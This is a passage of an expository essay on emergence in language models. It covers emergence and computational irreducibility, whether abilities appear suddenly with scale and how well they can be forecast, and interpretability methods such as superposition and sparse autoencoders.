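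| Sense of "emergent" | Pressure of a gas | Path of a lone glider | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to reconstruct from the basic laws | No | No | Yes, so far |
| Derivable only by simulation | No | No | Apparently |
| Not deducible even in principle | No | No | No |
| Absent in small models, present in large ones | No | Does not apply | Yes, if the jump is real |
| Not explicitly trained for | Does not apply | Does not apply | Depends on what counts as training |
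| Has a shorter description that still predicts | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish "knowledge-out" systems, such as gases and crystals, from "knowledge-in" systems, such as organisms, economies and language models. In a knowledge-out system, complex behaviour comes from many simple and nearly identical parts that follow simple rules. In a knowledge-in system, it comes from a complex environment whose structure the system has absorbed. Training a language model adjusts every weight individually to fit an enormous amount of text, so much of the model's cleverness may have come from the text. This is a problem for an impression Chalmers described in 1990. He wrote that neural networks feel more emergent than conventional programs because they seem to give something for nothing, with simple units in a simple arrangement producing clever behaviour. Researchers therefore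 can't establish emergence in a knowledge-in system from its behaviour alone, and have to look at the mechanism too.

Their account is less clear about how to tell emergent abilities from learned ones. They write that we would hardly call an ability emergent if extensive training had in effect programmed it into a model. But they accept flocking as a case of knowledge-in emergence, although evolution gave birds the habits that produce it. The difference may be that each bird follows a few local rules, such as staying close to its neighbours without hitting them, and these rules produce the movement of the flock. A language model would resemble a flock if researchers found a few such rules inside it.

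Emergence in the sense Krakauer and colleagues use makes a system easier to understand, because people can ignore most of the detail. In Bedau's sense it makes a system harder to understand, because people can work out what the whole does from its parts only by going through all the detail. People who argue that large models cannot be understood because their abilities are emergent therefore need "emergent" to mean something like what Bedau means.

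A system can be emergent in both senses. In general, the only way to tell whether a random starting pattern in the Game of Life will soon produce a glider is to run it. But Bedau points out that most of these patterns do, and that anyone who runs enough of them can measure the proportion, k, and state a simple law that a random pattern will soon produce a glider with probability k. The law is short and predictive, but it comes from observation, not from the rule for the cells.

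### Wolfram's argument that no short theory need exist

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram, in *What’s Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, an essay from August 2024, argues that a traditional science of machine learning is not to be had. His central concept is computational irreducibility, which is close to Bedau's idea of what only simulation can reveal. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no substantially quicker way to find its state after a million steps than to carry out the million steps. His argument has four premises:

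1. Even very simple programs often behave in complex ways, and much of this behaviour is computationally irreducible.
2. Training searches through possible programs and keeps what lowers the loss. Nothing in the search favours programs that people can understand.
3. Many programs do a given task more or less correctly, and most have no orderly mechanism. Training therefore tends to end at one that just happens to work.
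4. An irreducible process has no general explanation. People can trace its steps and see that it works, but they cannot say why in any shorter way.

He concludes that there will be no general account of how trained models work, and no traditional mathematical science of machine learning. He compares a trained model to a wall built from stones that were lying around. The wall stands, but the only explanation for its pattern is which stones were there.

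Wolfram supports the argument with miniature learning systems based on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change colour step by step according to the colours of nearby cells. In one experiment, each position at each step could follow either of two rules, and the choices of rule acted as a network's weights. The goal was a pattern that started from a single black cell and died out after exactly 50 steps. The program repeatedly changed one choice at random and kept the change unless it made the result worse. It reached the goal, but different runs found different solutions, most of them tangled. Wolfram could construct an orderly solution by putting a single instance of the second rule in the right place, but the search usually missed it. In other experiments, he designed readable arrays that computed small logical functions, while the arrays that the search found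 were smaller and looked random.

These experiments show that a search can succeed without producing anything readable. They are weaker evidence about large networks, partly because the result depends on the search method. When Wolfram started from a uniform array and always made the single most helpful change, he found what he calls a very "mechanical" solution to a lifetime problem of the same type. This method is closer to gradient descent than random changes are, but it got stuck when he used it to learn a numerical function.

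The lifetime task is also unusual because it has only one case, so any method that happens to give the right answer for that case succeeds. By contrast, there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers to add. A model that adds most of them correctly, including pairs that were not in its training data, can't depend on a separate coincidence for each. Its method must share some regularity with addition, even if people would find it hard to read.

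It is also uncertain whether tangled systems are irreducible. Wolfram expects that his trained systems use irreducible processes, but he judges this from their appearance and does not prove it. Strictly, irreducibility concerns how the work grows as a process continues, whereas a network calculates each word in a fixed number of layers. To apply the argument to a single output, he needs the different claim that no summary much shorter than the network itself predicts its behaviour well. Lillicrap and Kording suspect this too, but neither they nor Wolfram has shown it for a large language model.

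Training might have a short explanation even if trained models don't. Wolfram proposes part of one. He thinks irreducibility makes the effects of changes so varied that a search that has stopped making progress will almost always find a way out. This is a general claim about why training succeeds in a wide class of systems, the kind of claim that is missing according to the theory-gap view. It doesn't explain how well the trained model will work on new data, but it shows that Wolfram is more pessimistic about explaining trained models than about explaining training.

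He also allows for what he calls a loophole, which is that every irreducible system has pockets of reducibility, or aspects that people can predict by a shortcut. One example is the smooth behaviour of a gas, and he also mentions the smooth curves that developers see when they train large models. He doubts whether such regularities will reveal anything about how a model processes information.

### Simple laws for aggregates

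The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld had already worked out this loophole in detail for cellular automata. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, object that Wolfram's pessimism about complex systems assumes that people want perfectly precise forecasts. Usually they want approximate ones. So the two physicists grouped cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single coarse cell, and looked for a simpler rule that the coarse cells obey. For blocks of three, a successful coarse-graining satisfies

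C(A³ᵗ(x)) = Bᵗ(C(x))

where x is the starting row, A is one step of the original rule, B is one step of the simpler rule, and C is the replacement of blocks by coarse cells. Running the detailed system for 3t steps and then blurring the result gives the same answer as blurring the start and running the simple system for t steps.

One of their examples is rule 146, which is also one of the two rules in Wolfram's lifetime experiment. Under this rule, a cell turns black if it and both its neighbours were black, or if it was white and exactly one neighbour was black. The resulting patterns look random. Checking the cases shows that three adjacent black cells can arise only from five adjacent black cells one step earlier. If a coarse cell counts as black only when all three cells in its block are black, then it is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one coarse step before, which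 is the very simple rule 128. We can therefore predict, without simulating the disorder around it, that a solid stretch of 3,000 black cells will lose one cell at each end per step and be gone after 1,500 steps.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 simplest rules. They did not know whether the other 16 have none or whether finding one would take more computing power. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argue that the rules for larger and larger blocks tend to be simple, so that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse description at some scale.

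These results show that a system can have simple laws even when its details are irreducible, but those laws may not be useful. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that the two physicists knew to be provably irreducible. They found a coarse-graining that makes it completely predictable, but all people can learn from it is that the sequence white, black, white, black, white never appears after the first row, which is almost nothing about what rule 110 does.

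The results also do not carry over directly to neural networks. Israeli and Goldenfeld limit their conclusion to "systems whose complexity is the outcome of very simple rules", which are knowledge-out systems. Every cell in their automata follows the same rule, whereas every weight in a trained network has its own value. Wolfram's arrays fall between the two because they mix rules, and a coarse-graining of rule 146 alone does not provide a coarse-graining of a mixture.

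Still, systems that adapt can have simple aggregate patterns. Bedau describes a simulated population in which each creature had its own genes for finding food and its own mutation rate. Natural selection tended to push the mutation rates down into the same range, roughly between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. When the researchers scrambled all the food-finding genes at once, the rates rose sharply while the population adapted again, then returned to their earlier level. Nobody programmed this pattern in, and it is much simpler than the history of any one creature. Scaling laws describe a similar regularity in the loss of language models.

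However, finding an aggregate law is easier than deriving one. *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (2022) reports that simple large-scale models of the Game of Life predict well once researchers have fitted them to simulations, but that a model built up from the rule for the cells fails badly. A short calculation gives an idea of how that can happen. Suppose that a fraction p of the cells is alive, and treat each cell's eight neighbours as independent. The fraction alive one step later is then

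p′ = 28p³(1 − p)⁶ + 56p³(1 − p)⁵

The first term counts live cells with exactly two live neighbours, and the second counts all cells with exactly three. Repeating the calculation from p = 0.5 leads to a steady value of about 37%. Simulations from random starts settle at around 3%, because neighbouring cells are far from independent. A better derivation may still exist, but this failure does mean that a good fit can't replace the derivation from principles that the theory-gap view requires, and scaling laws are still mostly fits.

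### What averages leave out

The comparison with gases works because few people care what a particular molecule is doing. Users of a language model do care about particular abilities, and an aggregate such as the loss may barely change when a model gains one. Suppose that one word in a million in a test text is the answer to a three-digit sum. A model that guesses among 1,000 equally likely answers has a loss of 6.9 on each of those words. If it learns to add perfectly, its average loss falls by 0.0000069. If the average loss is 2, that is a drop of about 0.0003%, so a law that predicted the loss to within 0.1% could not show whether the model had learned to add.

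Accuracy on addition is an average over all possible sums, so it might obey an aggregate law of its own, but nobody knows which variables such a law would contain. Krakauer and colleagues point out that physicists usually study a phase transition by varying one quantity, such as temperature. When researchers plot an ability against "scale", that single axis stands for a huge number of interdependent parameters, a huge body of text, or both. Krakauer and colleagues add that there is no theory of which tasks a model will master just by getting larger and which require a change in its internal organisation. A law for addition would probably need a measure of how much relevant arithmetic the training text contains and in what forms, and theorists do not yet have a general way to describe data in such terms.

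## Abilities that appear suddenly with scale

Most claims that language models suddenly gain abilities go back to a survey by Wei and colleagues, who plotted scores that other researchers had published against the compute used to train each model. The models saw a few worked examples in the prompt and then had to solve a new case. Wei and colleagues looked for scores that stayed close to the level of random guessing up to some scale and then rose well above that level.

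In GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2020, accuracy on three-digit addition jumped from about 1% at 6 billion parameters to 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion, while loss fell smoothly with scale. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) compares this contrast to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average for a season.

The size at which an ability appears differs between model families. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion parameters, but Google's LaMDA models did so only at 68 billion. PaLM, a later Google model with 62 billion parameters, scored above chance on 14 tasks where the largest versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM had better data or a better architecture. Nobody has tested each difference separately, because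 that would take too many training runs.

Experts have also misjudged why a model failed. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without the major changes they had proposed.

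### How scoring can produce a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is about p¹⁰. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.98 lifts the score from 11% to 82%. Over the same range, the average number of wrong tokens per answer falls from 2 to 0.2, which is a large improvement but not a sudden new ability.

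The argument fits well with scaling laws. A loss of ℓ per token corresponds to a probability p = e^(−ℓ), so the score for ten tokens is e^(−10ℓ). Each row in the table below has half the loss of the previous row, as would happen under a simple power law if model size grew by the same factor each time.

| Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Wrong tokens per answer | Answers entirely right |
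|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

The model in the top row would probably score zero on a test of 1,000 questions, although it gets almost half of all tokens right. Small tests therefore make the jump look sharper than it is.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped as the models got larger. They then rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens you would have to change, insert or delete to get the right answer, and the improvement became smooth. With enough test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

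They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. At most 5 of its 39 scoring methods showed signs of emergence, and over 92% of the abilities that others had marked as emergent depended on just two, exact match and a multiple-choice grade. Neither gives credit for a near miss. They then produced "emergent" abilities in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

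For three-digit addition, the formula makes the jump smaller but does not remove it. If an answer has three digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting each digit right about 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. The per-digit rate still doubles between 6 and 13 billion parameters. The calculation is rough because carrying mistakes affect more than one digit and GPT-3 does not always process digits one at a time. But the largest model's score would have been less surprising to someone who knew that the smaller models already got more digits right than the 10% expected from guessing.

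### What a change of score leaves unexplained

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think this work fully dispelled the idea of emergence. One difficulty is that Schaeffer and colleagues already knew where the jumps were when they chose smoother scores, so their smooth curves were not forecasts. To forecast an ability, a developer would have to choose the score in advance, measure it on small models, extrapolate to larger ones, and convert the result back into the accuracy that users care about.

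A small error in predicting a model's accuracy per token becomes a large error in predicting its accuracy on whole answers. Suppose a developer predicts that a future model will get 95% of tokens right, give or take three percentage points. The model could then get anywhere from 43% to 82% of ten-token answers completely right, so the developer can't tell whether it will be reliable enough to use.

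Wei and colleagues had already measured the loss on the correct answers for six emergent BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even in small models whose scores were flat. They concluded that the scores could hide progress, but they could not predict the scale at which accuracy would rise. Schaeffer and other researchers returned to the question in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). As the title suggests, they did not think that a smoother score had solved the forecasting problem.

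Some jumps also remain when the scoring method changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives modular arithmetic and translation between French and English as examples. Du, Zeng and colleagues provide more detailed evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), which compares models by training loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints from each run on 12 sets of questions. On each set, the results for all three sizes fell on a single curve when plotted against loss. A small model that had trained long enough to reach a given loss did about as well as a larger one that reached it sooner.

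On eight of the sets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. The four were MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects; C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese; GSM8K, a set of math word problems; and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all stayed close to chance on these four sets.

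They then repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous scores. The probability the model gave to the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options (so lower is better), improved before the threshold, but a model can improve this score without learning any answers. With four options, a model that always gives each one 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that is certain of an option picked at random averages 1.5, so it could halve its score just by becoming less confident. Du and colleagues found that their models did no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

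Schaeffer and colleagues showed that LaMDA's sudden jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappear when performance is measured with the Brier score. Some of the smooth improvement they found may have come from the model becoming less overconfident on questions it still couldn't answer.

If an ability appears at a loss of η (eta), a scaling law gives the model size at which it should appear. With a fixed amount of data, the loss falls towards a floor, L∞, as L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, and it reaches η when

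N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

A developer who has found the threshold with one model can therefore estimate when the next one will cross it, as long as the data stay the same. The estimate is sensitive to errors. If α is 0.1 and the gap between η and L∞ is 10% smaller than the developer thinks, the model will have to be almost three times as large as estimated.

The value 2.2 also applies only to this mixture of text and this way of dividing it into tokens. Du and colleagues suggest that the four sets have a threshold because they are harder than the others. This is plausible, but nobody could have derived the number before a model crossed it, and it is unclear why school examinations and word problems share it.

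### One run at each size

Plots of ability against model size usually have one training run per size. But the result can depend on the seed, a number that fixes the random starting values and the order of the data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) trained small networks with hundreds of seeds and found that many apparent jumps could come from this variation.

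For one task, they trained networks to add numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each network size. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't, with few in between. As the networks got larger, the most common score jumped from low to high, but the share of runs that got more than 20% of the answers right mostly rose gradually.

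A made-up example shows how training each model size only once can mislead. Suppose five models of increasing size have a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of learning to add. A successful run scores 90%, and a failed run scores 2%. Averaged over many runs, the scores rise in even steps from about 11% to 81%. But if researchers train each size once, there is a 57% chance that they will see a single clean jump from 2% to 90%, which may come between any two neighbouring sizes. In most other cases the scores go up and down, so a larger model appears to have lost an ability that a smaller one had.

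Zhao and colleagues checked whether harsh scoring had created the two groups. They rescored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes continuously, and the groups remained. So they disagree with Schaeffer and colleagues about individual runs, which do tend to either learn the skill or not. They also disagree with the idea that a skill becomes available only at the size where the jump appears.

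The experiments did show a sudden change at smaller sizes. Networks with one layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were. Successful runs appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer (an attention head is a unit that selects which earlier tokens the network draws on). Most runs at those sizes still failed, so anyone who trained only one network per size would probably have overestimated the minimum capacity the task requires.

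The researchers could not afford to train large language models from scratch dozens of times. Instead, they took two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, gave the last attention layer and the output layer new random values, and trained the models further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the text, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it had not relearned how to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. With more than 20% MMLU questions, all 80 runs scored roughly 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached that level with only 10%. The runs also formed separate groups when measured by their loss on MMLU answers, but not when measured by overall training loss.

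This experiment is closer to practice than the one on addition, but it is mainly about learning an answer format, and only part of each model started from random values. We don't know how much runs of the largest models differ.

This is a data limit in the strict sense, because researchers could measure the odds of success at each size by repeating the training, without any new ideas. But training Olmo 3 with 80 different seeds would cost about $220 million. Even then, they would know only the odds and would still have to explain why one run produces a general procedure for addition and another does not.

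Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) partly provide such an explanation in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia, a set of public language models with many checkpoints saved during training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ten models of each size, each trained with a different random seed. In one test, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of digits. All the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Models of the same size learned it at different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

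In each run the researchers examined, the ability appeared when certain attention heads changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to picking out particular tokens. One kind of head attended to the previous token and another found the earlier digit to copy. In the last checkpoint before the ability appeared, the researchers replaced the attention patterns of 16 heads with those from the next checkpoint. This restored most of the missing performance, which is good evidence that learning the patterns was the bottleneck. In an artificial task where they knew the correct pattern, they nudged the network towards it from the start, and the network learned smoothly and almost at once.

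Knowing the mechanism behind an ability can also help researchers forecast when it will appear. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when individual small models would gain an ability by watching for an earlier internal change that the ability depends on. That change alone was not enough to predict the ability, because in one artificial language it also appeared in all ten runs in which Howe had blocked the ability. A stricter rule based on the whole mechanism gave no false alarms and predicted the exact order in which the runs succeeded. The method works only for abilities whose mechanism researchers have already found in other models, and Howe tested it only on small models.

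### Many jumps and a smooth total

If models learn skills abruptly, it may seem odd that their overall loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain both with three assumptions:

1. Predicting text requires a long list of separate skills and facts, and a model has either learned each one or not.
2. Models learn the most useful ones first, and larger models get further down the list.
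3. The frequency with which text calls on each skill follows a power law.

Number the skills from the most to the least common, and suppose that each token depends on one skill. The share of tokens that depend on skill k is

pₖ = k^−(α+1) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Tokens have an average loss of b if the model lacks the relevant skill and a lower loss, a, if it has it. After the model has learned the first n skills, its average loss is

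Lₙ = a + (b − a) × (the sum of pₖ over all k greater than n)

For large n, we can replace the sum with an integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity, which equals n^−α/α. The result is

Lₙ − a ≈ (b − a) n^−α / (αZ)

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size, N. The loss above the floor a is then proportional to N^−α, which is a scaling law.

Setting α = 1 makes the arithmetic easy, though it is much larger than the values for language models. The most common skill then covers 61% of tokens. A model with the first 10 skills lacks the right one for 5.8% of tokens, and a model with the first 100 lacks it for 0.6%. Each new skill arrives all at once, but most are so rare that adding one barely changes the total share of tokens covered.

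The model also links the parameter exponent to the data exponent, which researchers can measure separately. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, the rarest skill it can learn from D examples has a share proportional to 1/D. n is then proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), so the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). For instance, a parameter exponent of 0.083 implies a data exponent of 0.077.

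Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset of 500 small tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each task was to determine whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Networks learned the individual tasks abruptly, roughly from the most common to the rarest, while the average loss followed a smooth power law. This shows that the mechanism can work when the data have the right structure, which the researchers built into this dataset.

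The evidence from language models is mixed. Michaud and colleagues tested seven Pythia models, and the loss of the six smallest followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest did not fit. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, as their hypothesis predicts, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that the tokens that improved gradually depend on several skills at once, as height depends on many genes. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since a gradual improvement could come from many small jumps or from no jumps at all. They also grouped tokens automatically into candidate skills and found, tentatively, that the sizes of the groups were consistent with the exponent.

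*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. It proposes the Domino model instead, in which a network learns skills one after another. This gives equal exponents for parameters and steps, which seems closer to published results. But when the frequency of the kth skill is proportional to 1/k, both models wrongly predict that larger networks would not improve.

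The derivation gets one power law from another, so it moves part of the puzzle from the network to the data by leaving unexplained why the skills that text requires have these frequencies. It also treats the order of learning as fixed, but Baherwani and colleagues found that networks trained with different random seeds learned the parts of an artificial task in different orders. Frequency may set the rough order, with chance deciding the details. Networks simple enough to solve exactly also learn in steps, and their mathematics offers a way to investigate this.

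Even so, the quantization model shows that a smooth loss curve is no evidence that abilities improve smoothly. Developers cannot use it to predict which skill comes next, because they would need a list of skills and their frequencies before training. Researchers currently look for skills in models that have already learned them.

### How well researchers can forecast task performance

Some forecasts of task scores still work well. Forecasters usually predict a model's loss from its compute, then its task score from that loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to predict their scores from the loss. On the others, as models got better at predicting text, scores jumped, fell, rose and then fell, or showed no clear trend.

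The results also depended on details of the experiment. Changing the text used to measure the loss could change which of two training datasets seemed better. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean curve in another that used some of the same training data. Lourie, Hu and Cho allow that better techniques could fix some of these problems. They also call for a theory that explains why predictable scaling occurs and exactly when it fails.

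Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They fit the logarithm of accuracy directly to the training budget, without predicting the loss first, and keep the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed. A simple power law fit the results on several popular tests, in models with up to 17 billion parameters, and extrapolated better than the two-step method. The two findings are compatible, because a consistent series of models and well-behaved tests can give reliable curves even if most tasks in a more varied collection do not.

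Two papers from 2026 improve on the usual curves by using more detailed measurements. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to forecast the accuracy of language models, using 144 past training runs with scores on 66 tasks each. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. A standard curve had an average error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. The network received the probabilities that the language model gave to 256,000 separate tokens, and it did worse when it received only their average, so averaging discards information that matters for particular abilities.

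In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measured how well a language model predicts each token of an expert's worked solution. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the next step. They used checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to forecast its accuracy on ten tests after 1.4 million steps. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from the loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. However, the method was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests, and no single measure of agreement with the expert worked best everywhere. Patel and colleagues did not test these accuracy forecasts on hard reasoning problems or on models of other sizes.

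Both methods mostly predict the later part of a training run from its beginning. This helps a developer decide whether to continue, but it is easier than predicting, before training starts, what a much larger model will do.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that careless experiments had made this harder problem seem worse than it is. Small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. When the researchers tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not see a scaling law in models with 4 to 34 million parameters, but with 256 combinations they got an accurate one. They also rely on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data, which agrees with Du and colleagues' findings. But they warn that small errors still compound when researchers extrapolate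 to large models, and that even a perfect forecast of the loss often does not reveal which abilities a model will have.

All of these forecasts require a test for the ability in question, so developers cannot use them to anticipate an ability that nobody has thought to test for.

### Which problems need a theory

Better measurement would settle some of these disputes, but it would not explain why training produces particular skills at particular points.

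| Finding | What better measurement can settle | What a theory would have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match scores jump | Whether the model was already improving token by token | How fast it improves on each task |
| Some scores leave chance at a certain loss | Where the threshold is for other data and tasks | Why it is there |
| Some runs learn a skill and others of the same size don't | The odds of success at each size | Why the odds rise and what sets the minimum size |
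| Overall loss falls smoothly | Whether individual skills arrive in jumps | Which skills the data require and in what order models learn them |
| Only some tasks scale predictably | Which tasks do, in a given set-up | How to tell in advance |

Researchers could score GPT-3's answers to three-digit addition problems digit by digit and, with enough money, train each size of the model many times. They might find that the jump in accuracy with size was mostly an effect of exact-match scoring and a lucky or unlucky training run. But they would need a theory that relates the training text to the skill to predict, from the text alone, that a model would learn to carry digits at around 13 billion parameters and not at 1 billion or 500 billion.

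The forecasts are only indirect evidence for choosing between the complexity view and the theory-gap view. Howe's results fit the complexity view because they depend on knowing the mechanism behind an ability. But Hu and colleagues improved their forecasts without analyzing any model's internals or having a theory of training, and their forecaster is itself a neural network with 19.5 million parameters. More accurate forecasts therefore do not by themselves show that anyone understands large models better. It also matters whether a forecast comes from a known mechanism, a theory of training or a pattern in past runs, because a pattern may not hold when developers change the architecture or the data.

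## How far a trained model can be read

Howe could forecast when a small model would gain an ability because other researchers had already found the mechanism behind it. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find such mechanisms by reverse-engineering trained networks into parts and algorithms that people can understand. Supporters of the complexity view expect it to succeed, given enough effort. Their argument has three premises:

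1. Researchers can get all the data they need about a trained model.
2. The model consists of parts that people can understand, and its behaviour follows from how the parts combine.
3. Better tools and more labour can find these parts and turn them into an account short enough to use.

If all three are true, large models will stop being inference-opaque without any new theory of training.

The first premise is nearly true, because researchers can record and change every activation. But they can't run the model on every input. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token prompts, so any claim about what a part of the model does is based on a tiny sample. The other two premises are much more doubtful.

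### Why neurons seem to have several meanings

Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. Each number that comes out of an MLP's nonlinear rule is the activation of one neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes what an easily readable neuron would look like. Its activation would be high on the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and changing it would push the model's output towards or away from blue things.

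Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If most neurons are like this, a list of what each neuron responds to will not explain much.

The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues developed in toy models in 2022. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a pattern of activation across several neurons. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the features must be sparse, meaning that only a few are present in any one input, and the network must tolerate some interference between them.

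*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a blog post for general readers, illustrates the idea with two neurons that represent five concepts. We can make this exact by treating the two activations as coordinates on a plane and giving the features cat, law, rain, tennis and bread directions 72° apart, in that order around a circle. When a feature is present, the network adds an arrow of length 1 in its direction. A later layer measures how far the sum of the arrows extends in a feature's direction, and counts the feature as present if the reading is above 0.5.

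| Features present | Cat | Law | Rain | Tennis | Bread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Cat and law | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| Cat and rain | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The network gets the first two rows right. In the last, it misses both features that are present and detects law, which is absent. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about one input in a thousand, so the network rarely makes such mistakes. If each were present in half of inputs, two or more would occur together in 81% of them, and the scheme would be useless.

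If the cat arrow points along the first neuron's axis, that neuron has an activation of 1 for cat and 0.31 for both law and bread. It therefore looks polysemantic, even though each feature has its own direction. Large models have far more dimensions, and two random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.01, compared with 0.31 for neighbours in the toy example.

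Superposition could explain why some neurons are polysemantic, but it isn't the only possible explanation. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature. People may also mistake one unfamiliar concept for several familiar ones. A commenter on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a neuron that responds to heat and also to two gases mixing. The neuron could be tracking entropy, though an observer might conclude that it has two meanings.

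### Learning a dictionary of features

If features are directions, researchers can look for the directions instead of reading neurons one at a time. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns a dictionary of features from a model's activations. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and save its activations, h, at one place in the network.
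2. Train an encoder that turns h into a much longer list of feature strengths, z, most of them zero.
3. Train a decoder, D, at the same time to rebuild the activations from the list, so that Dz is close to h. Each column of D is the direction of one feature.
4. Collect the passages of text on which each feature is strongest and work out what they have in common. Other language models often do this.
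5. Strengthen or weaken a feature inside the original model and check that the output changes as its label would suggest.

In the standard version, gradient descent trains the encoder and decoder to minimise the average of

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the feature strengths and multiplies the total by λ, which sets how heavily to penalise those strengths. In the toy example, the dictionary can rebuild the activations for cat with the single feature cat at strength 1, or with law and bread at 1.62 each, a total of 3.24. The penalty is smaller for the single feature cat, which is the right answer.

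But the same penalty can favour a wrong answer. When cat and rain occur together, the activations are identical to those for law at strength 0.62. Law at 0.62 has a lower total than cat and rain at 1 each, so a sparse autoencoder would identify law instead. The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. With λ = 0.2, the best strength for cat alone is 0.9 instead of 1, an effect that Barez and colleagues call shrinkage.

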